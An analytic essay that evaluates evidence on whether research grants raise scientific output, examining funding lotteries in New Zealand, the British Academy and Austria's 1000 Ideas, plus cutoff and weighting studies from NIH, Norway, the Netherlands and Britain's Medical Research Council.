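Several features of the New Zealand scheme could also have kept the measured difference small even if the money mattered. The grants last up to two years, and papers take time to write and publish, so an average follow-up of 3.8 years misses some of the papers the grants paid for. For a researcher who already holds several grants, one more project may barely change total output. Losers could also apply again the next year. Between 2013 and 2018, 21 applications lost the draw, but only 14 people had a lost draw as their best result. The other seven losses came from people who lost more than once or won in a different year.

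Philip Clarke, one of the trial's authors, told Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre (HERC) that the results were inconclusive and described the study as a proof of concept. That seems right. The trial showed that researchers can follow the winners and losers of a real funding lottery for several years and estimate an effect without relying on assumptions about how reviewers chose, but it did not establish whether the grants raised output.

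### The British Academy's draw and its applicants

Barnett and Clarke are now analysing a much larger lottery. In 2022, the British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, introduced a draw for its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to £10,000 for up to two years. Fellows of the Academy check each application against a quality threshold, and all that pass enter the draw. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), about 60 percent pass in each round. The latest round at the time had over 1,100 applications, so roughly 660 entered the draw, more than seven times as many as entered New Zealand's pool in seven years.

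The Academy wanted a simpler and more transparent procedure that would take less of its assessors' time. It also got about 70 percent more applicants than the 600 or so it had before. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 percent, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 percent. Black and Black British researchers' share of applications rose from 3 to 4 percent, and their share of awards rose from 2 to 3 percent.

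For both Asian and Black researchers, the share of awards rose by as much as the share of applications, so the change in who won seems to come mostly from the change in who applied. The gap between the two shares stayed at two percentage points for Asian researchers and one for Black researchers, so there is little sign that the new procedure improved either group's chances relative to other applicants. If every application in the pool has the same chance, the draw cannot produce a systematic gap, and any gap beyond chance or rounding must come from the quality check.

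The number of applicants might have grown without the lottery, for instance because universities had less money of their own for research. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, dealt with this by difference-in-differences. They compared the Small Research Grants with two other Academy schemes, the Postdoctoral Fellowship and the Mid-Career Fellowship, before and after the switch. In its basic form the calculation is:

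estimated effect = (after − before, in the scheme that changed) − (after − before, in the comparison schemes)

The share of applications from Asian and Asian British researchers rose by 6 percentage points in the small grants scheme, which switched to a lottery. Suppose the share had also risen by 2 points in the fellowships, which did not switch. This would suggest that the share in the small grants would have risen by 2 points without a lottery, so the estimated effect of the switch would be 6 − 2 = 4 points. The method assumes that the share would have changed by the same amount in both kinds of scheme without the lottery, which economists call parallel trends. Analysts can't check this directly, but they can check whether the schemes moved together in earlier years. Even if they did, a change that affected only the small grants at the time of the switch, such as a simpler form or extra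 publicity, would distort the estimate.

Thomas and colleagues found that about 500 more people applied each year. The number of applicants rose in every demographic category they examined, and both inside and outside the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities. The increase was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian researchers. Their abstract also reports a disproportionate decline in the number of white applicants, which is consistent with growth in every category only if the decline was in white applicants' share of the total.

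Most researchers who have entered a lottery report that it made little difference to how they applied. Of the New Zealand applicants who answered the survey in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, 75 percent said that the lottery did not affect how long they spent on the application, and 69 percent said the same of how they approached it. Their median estimate of the time they spent was ten days. One likely reason the lottery changed so little is that applicants still had to convince a panel before they could enter the draw. These answers are consistent with the British Academy's figures, because comparing application numbers can reveal additional applicants who would have stayed away under the old procedure, which a survey of applicants can't do.

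The Academy's lottery will estimate the effect of a small grant on today's larger pool of applicants, including researchers the lottery attracted. If current applicants have less access to other money than earlier applicants did, a grant may make more difference to them. The estimate would then overstate what the same grants achieved before 2022.

The results the British Academy announced in April 2025 cover applicants and awards, but not publications, careers or later funding. The Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because a three-year trial of two-year grants left too little time to collect data on research outcomes. The extension should produce a far larger comparison than New Zealand's, though a £10,000 grant may have a smaller effect.

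### Austria's 1000 Ideas programme

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) created the 1000 Ideas program to fund speculative research that its ordinary schemes would probably reject. The grants are worth up to about €175,000 and last two years. Technopolis, a research consultancy, evaluated the program for the fund in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026). The fund received 1,135 applications in five calls between 2020 and 2025 and awarded 107 grants, a success rate of 9 percent.

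Two members of the fund's scientific board first score each anonymous proposal from 1 to 5 on its potential to transform a field and on its approach. An international jury then focuses on high-scoring proposals, though its members may also pick out others. The jury decides which proposals are worthy of funding and which of those deserve money outright. The board confirms these choices and draws a similar number of winners from the remaining worthy proposals, using sealed letters. This is a draw with bypass, in which chance decides about half the awards.

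Two of the fund's practices affect how to interpret a comparison of draw winners with draw losers. First, the fund does not tell successful applicants whether the jury or the draw selected them, so colleagues can't think less of a draw winner for having been lucky. They could in New Zealand, where every grant holder has come through the lottery. Second, among rejected applicants, only draw losers may resubmit the same proposal in the next call, and since 2022 only they have received feedback, about half a page from the jury's review. If the feedback and the second chance help, the difference between winners and losers will understate the benefit of a grant compared with an ordinary rejection.

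Many applicants who lost the draw seem to treat the result as bad luck. Of those who applied again, 17 percent resubmitted their proposal unchanged and 24 percent made only superficial revisions, while 21 percent proposed a completely different idea.

### Did the Austrian grants make research more novel?

Vingre and colleagues conclude that 1000 Ideas funding "causally increases the novelty of research". They used difference-in-differences to compare the publications of all successful and all unsuccessful applicants, from three years before the funding decision to three years after it. These groups include applicants whose proposals the jury funded outright and the many whose proposals the board and jury rejected. The comparison does not use the draw, so the estimate is no better protected from selection bias than it would be in a scheme without a lottery.

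The analysis covers 363 applications with a full seven years of data. It includes only the 2020, 2021 and 2022 calls, which led to a total of 66 awards, because it requires three years of data after the decision. The evaluators estimated effects on six measures. Field-weighted citations compare a paper's citations with the norm for its field and year. Interdisciplinarity is the diversity of the fields that a paper cites. Semantic novelty is the distance between a paper's text and earlier work. Disruption is high when later papers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. The last two measures count citations in patents and in policy documents.

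| Outcome | Average in the full dataset | Estimated effect of funding | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field-weighted citations | 1.575 | 0.507 | 0.369 |
| Interdisciplinarity | 0.542 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Semantic novelty | 0.053 | −0.002 | 0.002 |
| Disruption | −0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Patent citations | 0.087 | −0.084 | 0.085 |
| Policy citations | 0.173 | 0.206 | 0.078 |

The claim about novelty rests on the table's second row. Funded applicants' papers came to cite a slightly wider range of fields. The increase was 0.027 on an index that averages 0.542, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. Semantic novelty, the measure closest to what people usually mean by novelty, moved slightly in the opposite direction and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A fairer summary would be that funding was followed by somewhat more interdisciplinary work.

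Even that finding is fragile. With six independent outcomes and no true effects, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one will be significant at the 5 percent level. The interdisciplinarity result has a p-value of about 0.04, so it would not be significant after a standard correction for six tests. The increase in policy citations is statistically stronger, but the evaluators play it down because it was weaker in their other comparisons, which is reasonable for a measure on which most papers score zero and a few score very high. However, they call the interdisciplinarity result robust even though it also weakened in those comparisons.

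One of the other comparisons is between funded applicants in 1000 Ideas and funded applicants in the Principal Investigator programme, the fund's main scheme for ordinary research projects, and it gives an estimate of 0.023. Another is a triple difference, which takes the gap in trends between funded and unfunded applicants in 1000 Ideas and subtracts the same gap in the Principal Investigator programme. It gives an estimate of 0.024. Both estimates are similar in size to the original 0.027, but neither is significant at the 5 percent level.

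The larger problem is that the jury, rather than the lottery, mostly determined which applicants were in each group. Vingre and colleagues report that funded and unfunded applicants had similar trends in interdisciplinarity before the decision (p = 0.68), which they take as support for a causal reading. But past trends may be a poor guide to a project that the applicant has only just thought of. Suppose that two historians have equally conventional records. One proposes to search satellite images for lost villages, the other to edit a set of letters, and the jury prefers the first. If the first historian would have pursued her idea in some form anyway, her next papers would cite more fields than her rival's even without a grant, and a difference-in-differences analysis would attribute that difference to the grant. This is a realistic worry for 1000 Ideas, since 48 percent of award holders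 said that the call had prompted an entirely new idea.

The survey provides some evidence against this explanation. Among respondents, 40 percent of award holders strongly agreed that their project offered new interdisciplinary perspectives, compared with 49 percent of unfunded applicants. If those answers are accurate, the jury did not favour interdisciplinary projects. However, applicants assessed their own projects after learning the result, so this evidence is not conclusive.

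The treatment of repeat applicants is another difficulty. For anyone who eventually won a 1000 Ideas grant, the evaluators kept only the first successful application and dropped the earlier failures. A researcher who lost the draw in 2020 and won in 2021 is therefore counted only in the funded group. Since only draw losers may resubmit the same proposal in the next call, dropping these failures probably removes some of the best-matched people from the comparison group. Classifying each person by the first draw they entered would avoid this.

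The lack of evidence for other effects warrants the same caution as New Zealand's result. The evaluators describe the effects on citations as limited, but a 95 percent interval around their estimate runs from about −0.2 to 1.2. The average paper in the dataset scores about 1.6, so the data are compatible with both a 14 percent fall and a 78 percent rise.

The evaluators also report that citation results vary more among funded 1000 Ideas applicants than among funded Principal Investigator applicants, and they attribute this to the conditions of the funding. After adjustment for average trends, the standard deviations are 3.01 and 2.45. Among unfunded applicants they are 2.97 and 2.52, a gap the evaluators treat as no difference because it is not statistically significant. Taken at face value, though, this gap is about four-fifths as large as the one among funded applicants, which suggests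 that the extra variation comes mainly from who applies to 1000 Ideas rather than from the funding.

An evaluation that used the draw would include only the worthy proposals that the jury did not fund outright, and would compare winners with losers within each call. Applicants who lost a draw would still count as losers if they won later. The fund's records should make this possible. The estimate would be free of selection bias in expectation but very imprecise, because chance decided perhaps 33 of the 66 awards in the first three calls. Vingre and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of draw winners and losers limits statistical power.

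### Does a lottery favour unconventional applicants?

The evaluators do use the draw for a different claim, concluding that novelty counts for more in selection under the lottery and past citations count for less. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre repeats this conclusion for a wider audience as evidence that the lottery changes what gets funded.

The evidence comes from a logit model (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes) that relates applicants' earlier publications to whether they won a grant, with separate estimates for proposals inside and outside the draw. The table gives the change in the probability of funding, in percentage points, when an applicant scores one standard deviation higher on a given measure.

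| Applicant's earlier publications | Outside the draw | In the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Field-weighted citations | −0.2 | −15.8 |
| Interdisciplinarity | −2.0 | +10.5 |
| Disruption | −0.4 | +52.6 |
| Semantic novelty | −2.0 | +3.3 |
| Policy citations | −38.0 | −30.9 |

A fair draw gives every proposal in the pool the same chance, so it cannot favour novelty. For a single draw, the true value of every figure in the right-hand column is therefore zero. If the more interdisciplinary applicants won more often, that was luck, and the next draw is as likely to favour the less interdisciplinary ones. The size of the figures points to a small and noisy sample. One standard deviation of disruption is associated with a 53-percentage-point higher chance of winning, with a standard error of 28 points.

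Outside the draw, there was hardly any link between past citations and success (an estimate of −0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.9), and inside it, highly cited applicants did markedly worse. These figures also do not fit the evaluators' description of the lottery as weakening that link.

Something besides luck may have contributed to the imbalance. Two of the five figures in the right-hand column, citations and interdisciplinarity, are significant at the 5 percent level. If the traits were independent, a fair draw would produce two or more such results about 2 percent of the time. The true probability may be considerably higher, because the traits are probably related and standard errors are less reliable in small samples. But the imbalance is large enough to justify checking the records. It could come from an outright award miscoded as a lottery win, or from pooling several calls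 with different odds if the applicants' publication profiles also changed from call to call. If the lottery winners really did start with more interdisciplinary records than the losers, any later comparison of their work would have to adjust for that difference.

One version of the claim is sound. Reviewers who rank proposals may favour or penalise certain kinds of applicant, and a draw prevents this among the proposals in the pool. If a jury's ranking put interdisciplinary applicants at a disadvantage, replacing it with a draw would on average fund more of them. The fund could measure this effect without knowing who won the draw, by comparing the average applicant in the pool with those the jury would have chosen from it.

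The survey gives no sign that the Austrian jury avoided risky ideas and left them to the lottery. Among applicants whom the jury funded outright, 57 percent strongly agreed that their idea was risky and had a significant chance of failure, compared with 46 percent of those who entered the draw and 40 percent of those whom reviewers rejected. The first two groups had only 30 and 39 respondents, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

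The Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! scheme was better suited to comparing a jury with a draw. According to the foundation, the jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals from a shortlist of 80 to 120. All eligible proposals then entered the lottery, including the jury's choices, so the drawn proposals were a random sample of everything eligible. Since both groups were funded, comparing their later results would show whether the jury could identify the proposals that would be most successful. It would not show the effect of the funding, because the jury's choices were funded regardless of the draw.

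### Did €16 million bring in €47 million?

The third claim concerns follow-on funding, the money researchers win after the grant under study. The Austrian Science Fund has spent €16.32 million on 1000 Ideas, and its grant holders have reported €47.5 million in later funding through Researchfish, an online system for recording grant results. Vingre and colleagues conclude that every euro the fund invested has "mobilized" at least three more. The ratio is slightly lower, at 2.9, but the larger problem is that "mobilized" implies the grants led to the later funding, which these totals alone can't show.

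Successful researchers keep winning grants, and some of this money would have come to them anyway. The reported total therefore doesn't show how much the awards added. The 107 awards average about €153,000 each, and the reported follow-on funding averages €444,000 per award. If researchers who lost the draw went on to win €400,000 each over the same period, the grant would have brought in an extra €44,000 per winner, or 29 cents for each euro spent. If they won only €100,000 each, the return would have been €2.25 per euro.

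It is also unclear how much of the €47.5 million recorded in Researchfish is connected with the projects. About 62 percent of award holders answered the evaluators' survey, and 12 of them reported a total of €6.2 million in follow-on funding. If non-respondents were equally successful, the total would be around €10 million, a fifth of the Researchfish figure and less than the programme cost. The evaluators suggest that the figures differ because the survey covered only money directly attributable to the project, while Researchfish entries may include large collaborative grants only partly connected to it. Researchfish lists 22 instances of further funding. If these make up the whole sum, they average €2.2 million each, about 14 times the size of a 1000 Ideas grant, and the smaller grant is unlikely to have been the sole cause of each larger one.

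The total may understate eventual follow-on funding, because some projects were still under way or had only recently finished, and 62 percent of surveyed award holders planned to apply for more later. Even if the total rises, a comparison group would still be needed to show how much of it resulted from the grants.

Grant holders themselves gave a more favourable account of what the grants changed. In the survey, 56 percent said that their project would not have happened without 1000 Ideas, and a further 30 percent thought that it might have. They may well be right, but a researcher who can't pursue one idea usually pursues another and may win money for that instead, so a grant can be essential to a project without raising its leader's later income.

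The draw would allow a direct test, because the Austrian Science Fund was among the largest sources of follow-on money and already knows how much it later awarded to the winners and losers of each draw. Comparing those amounts would miss funding from other bodies, such as the European Research Council, but would need no survey or bibliographic data. Part of the difference might also be a transfer from the fund's point of view. If its budget is fixed, a larger grant to a 1000 Ideas winner is one that another applicant did not get.

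In its reply to the evaluation, the FWF said it would continue 1000 Ideas as a separate programme if its budget for 2027 to 2029 allows. It will keep its use of randomisation flexible, depending on the competition and the quality of applications, and will set the criteria for a draw in advance and report on them afterwards. Those reports could preserve the information analysts need to reconstruct each pool and its odds. The FWF also plans to ask projects about obstacles, unexpected results and changes of direction. The answers would be much more informative if it asked applicants who lost the draw similar questions about the work they did instead.

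### Lotteries for firms

There have been larger lotteries for firms. The Netherlands has used a draw to distribute innovation vouchers, which help small firms buy outside research, and Manchester used one to distribute Creative Credits, which firms could spend on creative services. These lotteries can be studied in the same way as those for research grants.

A voucher, however, pays for a defined piece of work from a supplier, so an evaluator can find out fairly soon whether the winners commissioned projects that the losers did not. A research grant gives a scientist time to work on a question whose answer may take years to appear in print. Evidence that a voucher leads a firm to buy more research or design would therefore be weak evidence about whether a grant leads a scientist to discover more.

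## What do studies of applicants near the cutoff find?

Studies that compare applicants just above and just below the funding line mostly find that a narrow win brings a researcher more money later. Their estimates of the effect on publications range from none to a doubling. The most surprising finding is that near misses who carry on produce more influential work than narrow winners, but this may largely reflect which near misses carry on.

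### From a score to an estimate

A cutoff study starts with the reviewers' score for each proposal and the funding line, the lowest score the funder had enough money to support. The analyst converts each score to its distance from the line, which lets her combine panels and years that had different lines. If the line was 70, a score of 73 becomes +3 and a score of 68 becomes −2.

She then chooses how far from the cutoff an applicant can score and still be included, a range called the window. In a hypothetical scheme, each one-point range of scores contains 20 applicants. An applicant exactly at the cutoff would publish 10 papers without a grant. Each extra point goes with 0.2 more papers, and a grant adds 1 paper for any applicant who receives it.

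| Window | Applicants | Narrow winners' mean papers | Near misses' mean papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points either side | 400 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 points either side | 200 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 point either side | 40 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 1.2 |

All three differences exceed the true effect of 1 paper, because the winners had higher scores and would have published more even without the grant. Narrowing the window removes most of this selection bias but also excludes most of the applicants. With only 20 people on each side, one very prolific author could change the result.

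To use a wider window without the bias, the analyst fits one line to the applicants below the cutoff and another to those above it, then measures the jump between the two lines at the cutoff. Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani (2023), in *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines*, use this model, to which they add controls for the researchers' traits:

Y = a + τW + b(x − c) + dZ(x − c) + error

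Here Y is the outcome, x is the score and c is the funding cutoff. W is 1 for funded applicants, and Z is 1 for applicants at or above the cutoff. The slope is b below the cutoff and b + d above it, and τ is the jump at the cutoff. In the hypothetical scheme, the line fitted below the cutoff reaches 10 papers at that point, and the line fitted above it reaches 11. The estimate is therefore 1 paper, and it uses all 400 applicants.

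If output follows a curve as scores rise, straight lines fitted on each side of the cutoff can reach it at different heights even when the grant had no effect. This risk grows with the width of the window, so analysts usually try several widths. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared applicants within 5 points of the cutoff without fitting a slope, then used a straight line for a 10-point window and a cubic curve for a 25-point window. The results were consistent, which makes it less likely that the choice of window produced them.

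### When funding does not follow the scores

Some funders make exceptions to their own rankings. At the Research Council of Norway, which Adda and colleagues studied, boards largely follow the review panels' rankings but fund some applications out of order. Because boards make these exceptions for a reason, comparing funded with unfunded applicants near the cutoff would bring back selection bias.

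A fuzzy cutoff study deals with this by comparing everyone just above the line with everyone just below it, whether or not they got the money. It then divides the jump in the outcome at the line by the jump in the share funded. Lottery studies use the same division to correct for losers who found money elsewhere, and both uses need similar assumptions.

Suppose 80 percent of applicants just above the line get a grant, compared with 20 percent of those just below, and those just above publish 0.9 more papers on average. The effect of receiving the money is then 0.9 / (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.5 papers. In practice, analysts do this division with two regressions. The first predicts whether each applicant is funded from their score and which side of the line they are on, and the second relates the outcome to that prediction.

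The analyst also has to know where the cutoff was. Adda and colleagues lacked complete records of which panel had judged each application, so they estimated a cutoff for each programme and year. They used the 15th percentile of the funded applications' grades, so that a few funded applications with unusually low grades would not lower the estimate. Where a programme had funded nobody, they used the 85th percentile of the unfunded grades. The panels' agreed grades were whole numbers, too coarse to show who was close to the cutoff, so they used the average of the individual reviewers' grades. An estimated cutoff will be wrong for some panels, which blurs the jump at the cutoff and makes the results less precise.

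A more serious problem arises if someone can nudge chosen proposals across the line. Suppose a programme officer knows that the line will fall at 70 and persuades the panel to raise a favourite from 69 to 71. If this happens often, applicants whom the officer thought especially promising will end up among the narrow winners instead of the near misses. This leaves too few proposals just below the line and too many just above it, so analysts test for a break in the number of proposals at that point. Wang and colleagues estimated a break of −0.11 with a standard error of 0.076, which is compatible with no nudging. But the test can miss swaps, in which one proposal moves up and another moves down, because the numbers on each side stay the same.

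Analysts can also check whether narrow winners and near misses were similar before the decision. Wang and colleagues compared 561 narrow winners with 623 near misses on ten traits, including sex, experience, earlier papers and earlier citations, and found no significant differences. Another check is to look for jumps in outcomes where the funding decision did not change. If outcomes also jump between applicants ranked third and fifth above the line, who were all funded, something other than money is responsible for that jump.

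### Publications

In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, the economists Jacob and Lefgren (2011) were the first to use a fuzzy cutoff study on research grants. They examined all applications from 1980 to 2000 for the R01, the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 was worth roughly $1.7 million but led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. In a companion study of NIH postdoctoral fellowships, they also found about one extra publication, an increase of 20 percent. The percentages differ because established scientists publish more than recent graduates, with baselines of about 14 and 5 papers respectively.

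Near misses may find other money, so an extra paper may cost less than $1.7 million. If they replaced 80 percent of that amount, the winners would have had only $340,000 more to spend. In Wang and colleagues' sample of junior scientists, an R01 averaged $1.3 million over five years, but near misses received only $0.27 million less from the NIH over that period than narrow winners did. The effect in the American data may therefore be small more because scientists there can easily replace a lost grant than because they do little with the money.

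Norway is a useful comparison because its Research Council is the main funder in every discipline, so rejected researchers have few alternatives. Adda and colleagues used 13,474 graded applications from 6,665 researchers, submitted between 2012 and 2018. They counted articles from the second to the fourth year after the application, to allow time for publication. A grant added 5.14 articles, a 57 percent increase over the average of 9.07 among unfunded applicants. The gain was larger in programmes open to all topics and smaller for researchers with less than ten years of experience. Grants had no effect on patents overall, though in technology they increased citations to researchers' patents.

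The Norwegian estimate is surprisingly large. Funded applicants published 12.1 articles on average, 3 more than unfunded applicants. If reviewers favour productive researchers, this raw difference should exceed the effect of the grant, but the cutoff estimate is well above it. When Adda and colleagues weighted publications by their citations, the estimated effect was 303, compared with a raw difference of 118 and an average of 179 for unfunded applicants. A grant would then almost triple a researcher's citation-weighted output within four years. The estimates may be high because researchers near the cutoff gain more than those with higher scores, who perhaps already have other support. But the fuzzy method also magnifies errors when it divides by the jump in funding, and the cutoffs themselves were estimated. The study is therefore good evidence that grants raised output, but weaker evidence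 that they raised it by half.

The results of earlier cutoff studies, which Adda and colleagues review, vary just as widely. In Chile, grants increased the number of publications but not their quality. Grants from a Dutch technology foundation had a measurable effect in calls on set themes but not in its general programme. In Japan, grants to economists increased both papers and citations. The largest effect was in an emergency programme that supported more than 28,000 Soviet scientists after the end of the USSR, where a grant more than doubled publications. Soviet scientists had lost most of their usual funding, so those refused a grant had little hope of finding other money.

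If grants matter most where other money is scarce, that would explain much of this variation, but not all of it. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the main source of grants for young scientists in the Netherlands and found no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two. Narrow winners had published more than the lowest-ranked applicants, but they had also done so before the competition. The estimate from New Zealand's lottery was also close to zero, though it was too imprecise to be strong evidence either way.

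Counting articles may miss part of a grant's effect, because the grant may pay for a more ambitious project that yields one long paper instead of three short ones.

### Follow-on funding and the Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of early success in science to bring further success, after the line in Matthew's gospel that those who have will be given more. The effect is hard to test with ordinary career data because a scientist who wins several grants in a row may have benefited from the first, or may simply be good at research.

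Bol and colleagues tested it with early-career grants of €250,000 that the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research (NWO) awarded to recent PhDs. The funding rule was unusually strict in that every winner had a higher score than every loser, so the study did not need the fuzzy method. The researchers compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

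| Later outcome | Near misses | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for NWO's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won NWO's mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Neighbouring groups elsewhere in the ranking, such as the lowest-ranked winners and those just above them, did not differ in their chance of winning a mid-career grant. This makes it hard to attribute the jump at the cutoff to ability, which should rise gradually through the ranking.

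Four years after the competition, narrow winners had received about €40,000 more than near misses from NWO and the European Research Council, and after eight years about €180,000 more. These figures exclude the original €250,000 grant, so each euro of it brought in roughly another 72 cents. Over the whole period, narrow winners accumulated more than twice as much as near misses, so up to half of what the winners raised would have come to them anyway.

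Part of the gap arose because fewer near misses applied for the mid-career grant, and the figures in the table allow a rough estimate of how much. Among those who applied, 10 / 40 = 25 percent of near misses and 26 / 59 = 44 percent of narrow winners won the grant. If near misses had applied as often as winners but succeeded at their own rate, 0.59 × 0.25, or about 15 percent, would have won, closing about 5 points of the 16-point gap. Using the winners' success rate instead, the difference in applications accounts for about 8 points. Applying less often therefore explains roughly a third to a half of the gap, and lower success among those who applied explains the rest.

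Near misses who did apply may have been less successful because reviewers took the winners' earlier grant as a sign of quality. Bol and colleagues consider this likely, since the grant did not raise the winners' publications or citations. They also point out that the money may have given winners time to write a better second proposal. Hiding past awards from reviewers would narrow the gap if reviewers are favoring earlier winners, but it would do much less if winners write better proposals.

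RoRI looked for the Matthew effect in a much larger dataset of more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in four countries. Early winners were more likely to win again, but they also tended to be stronger applicants, so RoRI also compared narrow winners with near misses. It concluded that the Matthew effect comes largely from funded researchers applying more often, and much less from reviewers favouring them. The Dutch figures indicate a smaller role for applications. However, the Dutch comparison of success rates includes only people who chose to apply again, so it is less reliable than the comparison of all narrow winners with all near misses.

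Most of the Dutch applicants who narrowly missed out and then stopped entering these competitions were still working as academic scientists in the Netherlands. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, because someone who missed by one rank may wrongly conclude that another attempt is hopeless. Vincent Traag, who led the RoRI study, makes the same suggestion and adds that funders could offer bridge funding to strong applicants who narrowly miss out.

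*Science Utopia* (2026) adds a little further evidence from simulated research communities whose scientists are played by language models. In three simulated worlds of 500 researchers each, narrow winners received 1.5 units less funding than near misses over the next three years (95 percent interval for the difference, −14.5 to +11.5). All the simulated near misses applied again, so the result is consistent with the idea that real narrow winners get more later funding largely because real near misses stop applying. But simulated researchers have no living expenses and no reason to feel discouraged unless someone programs one, and the interval includes differences in either direction.

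### Do near misses become better scientists?

Wang and colleagues found, more surprisingly, that scientists who narrowly missed a grant but stayed in the NIH system went on to publish more influential papers than narrow winners who stayed. The study covered R01 applications from 1990 to 2005 by scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years, and followed them for ten years. A near miss made a scientist about 12.6 percentage points more likely to disappear from the NIH system for good. The near misses who stayed published about as many papers as the narrow winners who stayed, but in the first five years 16.1 percent of their papers were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the narrow winners' papers. The near misses' papers also received 18.8 percent more citations in that period and 11 percent more in the following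 five years.

Wang and colleagues tested several explanations, such as near misses moving to new topics, changing institutions or finding better-known collaborators. These explanations did not account for the gap, either alone or together. The researchers suggest that failure may teach scientists something or make them work harder.

The gap is less certain than the simple comparison of top papers suggests. That comparison has a p-value below 0.001, but it treats every paper as a separate observation, and papers by the same scientist tend to resemble each other. The fuzzy cutoff estimates provide weaker evidence of the near misses' advantage, which is 6.1 percentage points in the share of top papers (p = 0.041) and 9.67 citations per paper (p = 0.046).

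A larger problem is survivor bias, which arises when a study follows only the people who stayed in science. If rejection drives out the weakest scientists, the rejected applicants who remain will look better than the winners even if nobody learned anything from failing.

Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out with a test they call conservative removal. More near misses than narrow winners had left, so they removed winners from the comparison until the same share of each group remained. They removed the winners who had published the most papers but the fewest top papers, which raised the remaining winners' success rate about as much as possible. Near misses still did better. The near misses and winners who remained had also been similar before the decision, which suggested that those who left were not unusually weak.

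The test would be convincing if everyone who stayed after a near miss would also have stayed after a win. The remaining winners would then include the counterparts of the remaining near misses, and removing the weakest winners would favor the winners as much as possible. RoRI's researchers found a reason to doubt that assumption. In their data too, near misses who applied again had a higher citation impact than narrow winners who applied again. They think this is probably because rejected scientists apply again mainly if their research has gone well in the meantime, while funded scientists may apply again regardless.

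An example shows how this makes the test fail. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses, and that missing the grant has no effect on anyone's work. In each group, one person's papers receive 1 citation on average, another's receive 2, and so on up to 100. Every second winner stays, regardless of citations, so the 50 who remain have averages of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 100, with a mean of 51. Among the near misses, only the 40 most cited stay, and their mean is 80.5. Conservative removal takes out the 10 least-cited remaining winners, which raises the winners' mean to 61. The near misses are still ahead by 19.5 citations, entirely because of who stayed.

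Comparing the two groups' earlier records would not reveal the problem, because in this example people decide whether to stay after seeing how their later work turns out. Two scientists with identical records when they first apply may have very different luck over the next three years, and only the lucky one applies again.

The safest comparison includes everyone, whether or not they stayed. Suppose that 85 percent of narrow winners and 73 percent of near misses stay, that each of them publishes 20 papers, and that those who leave publish nothing. With the success rates that Wang and colleagues found, the winners produce 0.85 × 20 × 0.133 = 2.3 top papers per original applicant and the near misses 0.73 × 20 × 0.161 = 2.4, so the near misses' advantage almost disappears. In reality, some people who leave the NIH system keep publishing. Wang and colleagues counted scientists as staying if they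 applied for or received another NIH grant, so someone who behaved like the discouraged Dutch applicants would have counted as gone while still doing research. They got similar results when they instead defined staying as continuing to publish, but that definition also excludes anyone who stopped publishing.

The evidence on leaving is therefore firmer than the evidence on improvement. The estimate of 12.6 percentage points covers all the applicants near the cutoff, so survivor bias can't affect it. The emergency grants to Soviet scientists also made recipients more likely to remain in science. A funder has better grounds for expecting a grant to keep people in research than for expecting it to produce more papers.

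### Weighting applicants instead of using a cutoff

Some funders' records have no usable cutoff, so analysts have to make winners and losers comparable in another way. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, published in June 2026, Charitini Stavropoulou and Ian Viney used propensity score weighting to study early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council. Of 2,030 people who applied between 2006 and 2016, 859 reached the final selection board. Stavropoulou and Viney removed 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won an early-career award elsewhere, which left 814, half of them successful.

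Stavropoulou and Viney first estimated each applicant's probability of success from traits such as age, sex, ethnicity, institution, previous publications and previous research income. Winners tended to be younger, and more of them had held research funding or applied to these schemes before. The study then weighted winners and losers by these estimates, as an analyst would weight a lottery's entries by their known chances. After weighting, the recorded differences between the two groups almost disappeared.

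The award made no measurable difference to publications. The estimate was almost exactly zero, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.14 standard deviations either way. Award winners did have much higher research income later, by 0.6 standard deviations for total income and 1.2 for income from grants they led. The Dutch study found the same pattern.

Successful women also received more citations than unsuccessful women, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the same was not true of men. Stavropoulou and Viney suggest that maternity provision and mentoring made the awards more valuable to women. Of the 24 women they interviewed, 14 had taken maternity leave during the award. However, finding a significant effect for women and not for men does not establish that the effects differ. Comparing the published estimates for women and men directly gives p-values between about 0.05 and 0.09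 on the three citation measures, so the difference between the sexes could be due to chance.

Weighting is weaker evidence than a cutoff study because it can only balance applicants on what the records contain, and the records omit the quality of the idea. In a cutoff study, the reviewers' score would already reflect that quality, so an applicant whose idea impressed them much more than the others would probably score too far above the cutoff to be in the comparison.

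Of the two British results, the lack of a gain in publications is more convincing than the gap in research income. Selection bias should favour the winners, so it could have created some of the income gap. It is less likely to have hidden a gain in publications, since the board would have had to choose people who were going to publish less than those it rejected. Removing the 45 applicants who found awards elsewhere probably also widened the income gap, because they were among the losers most able to attract funding.

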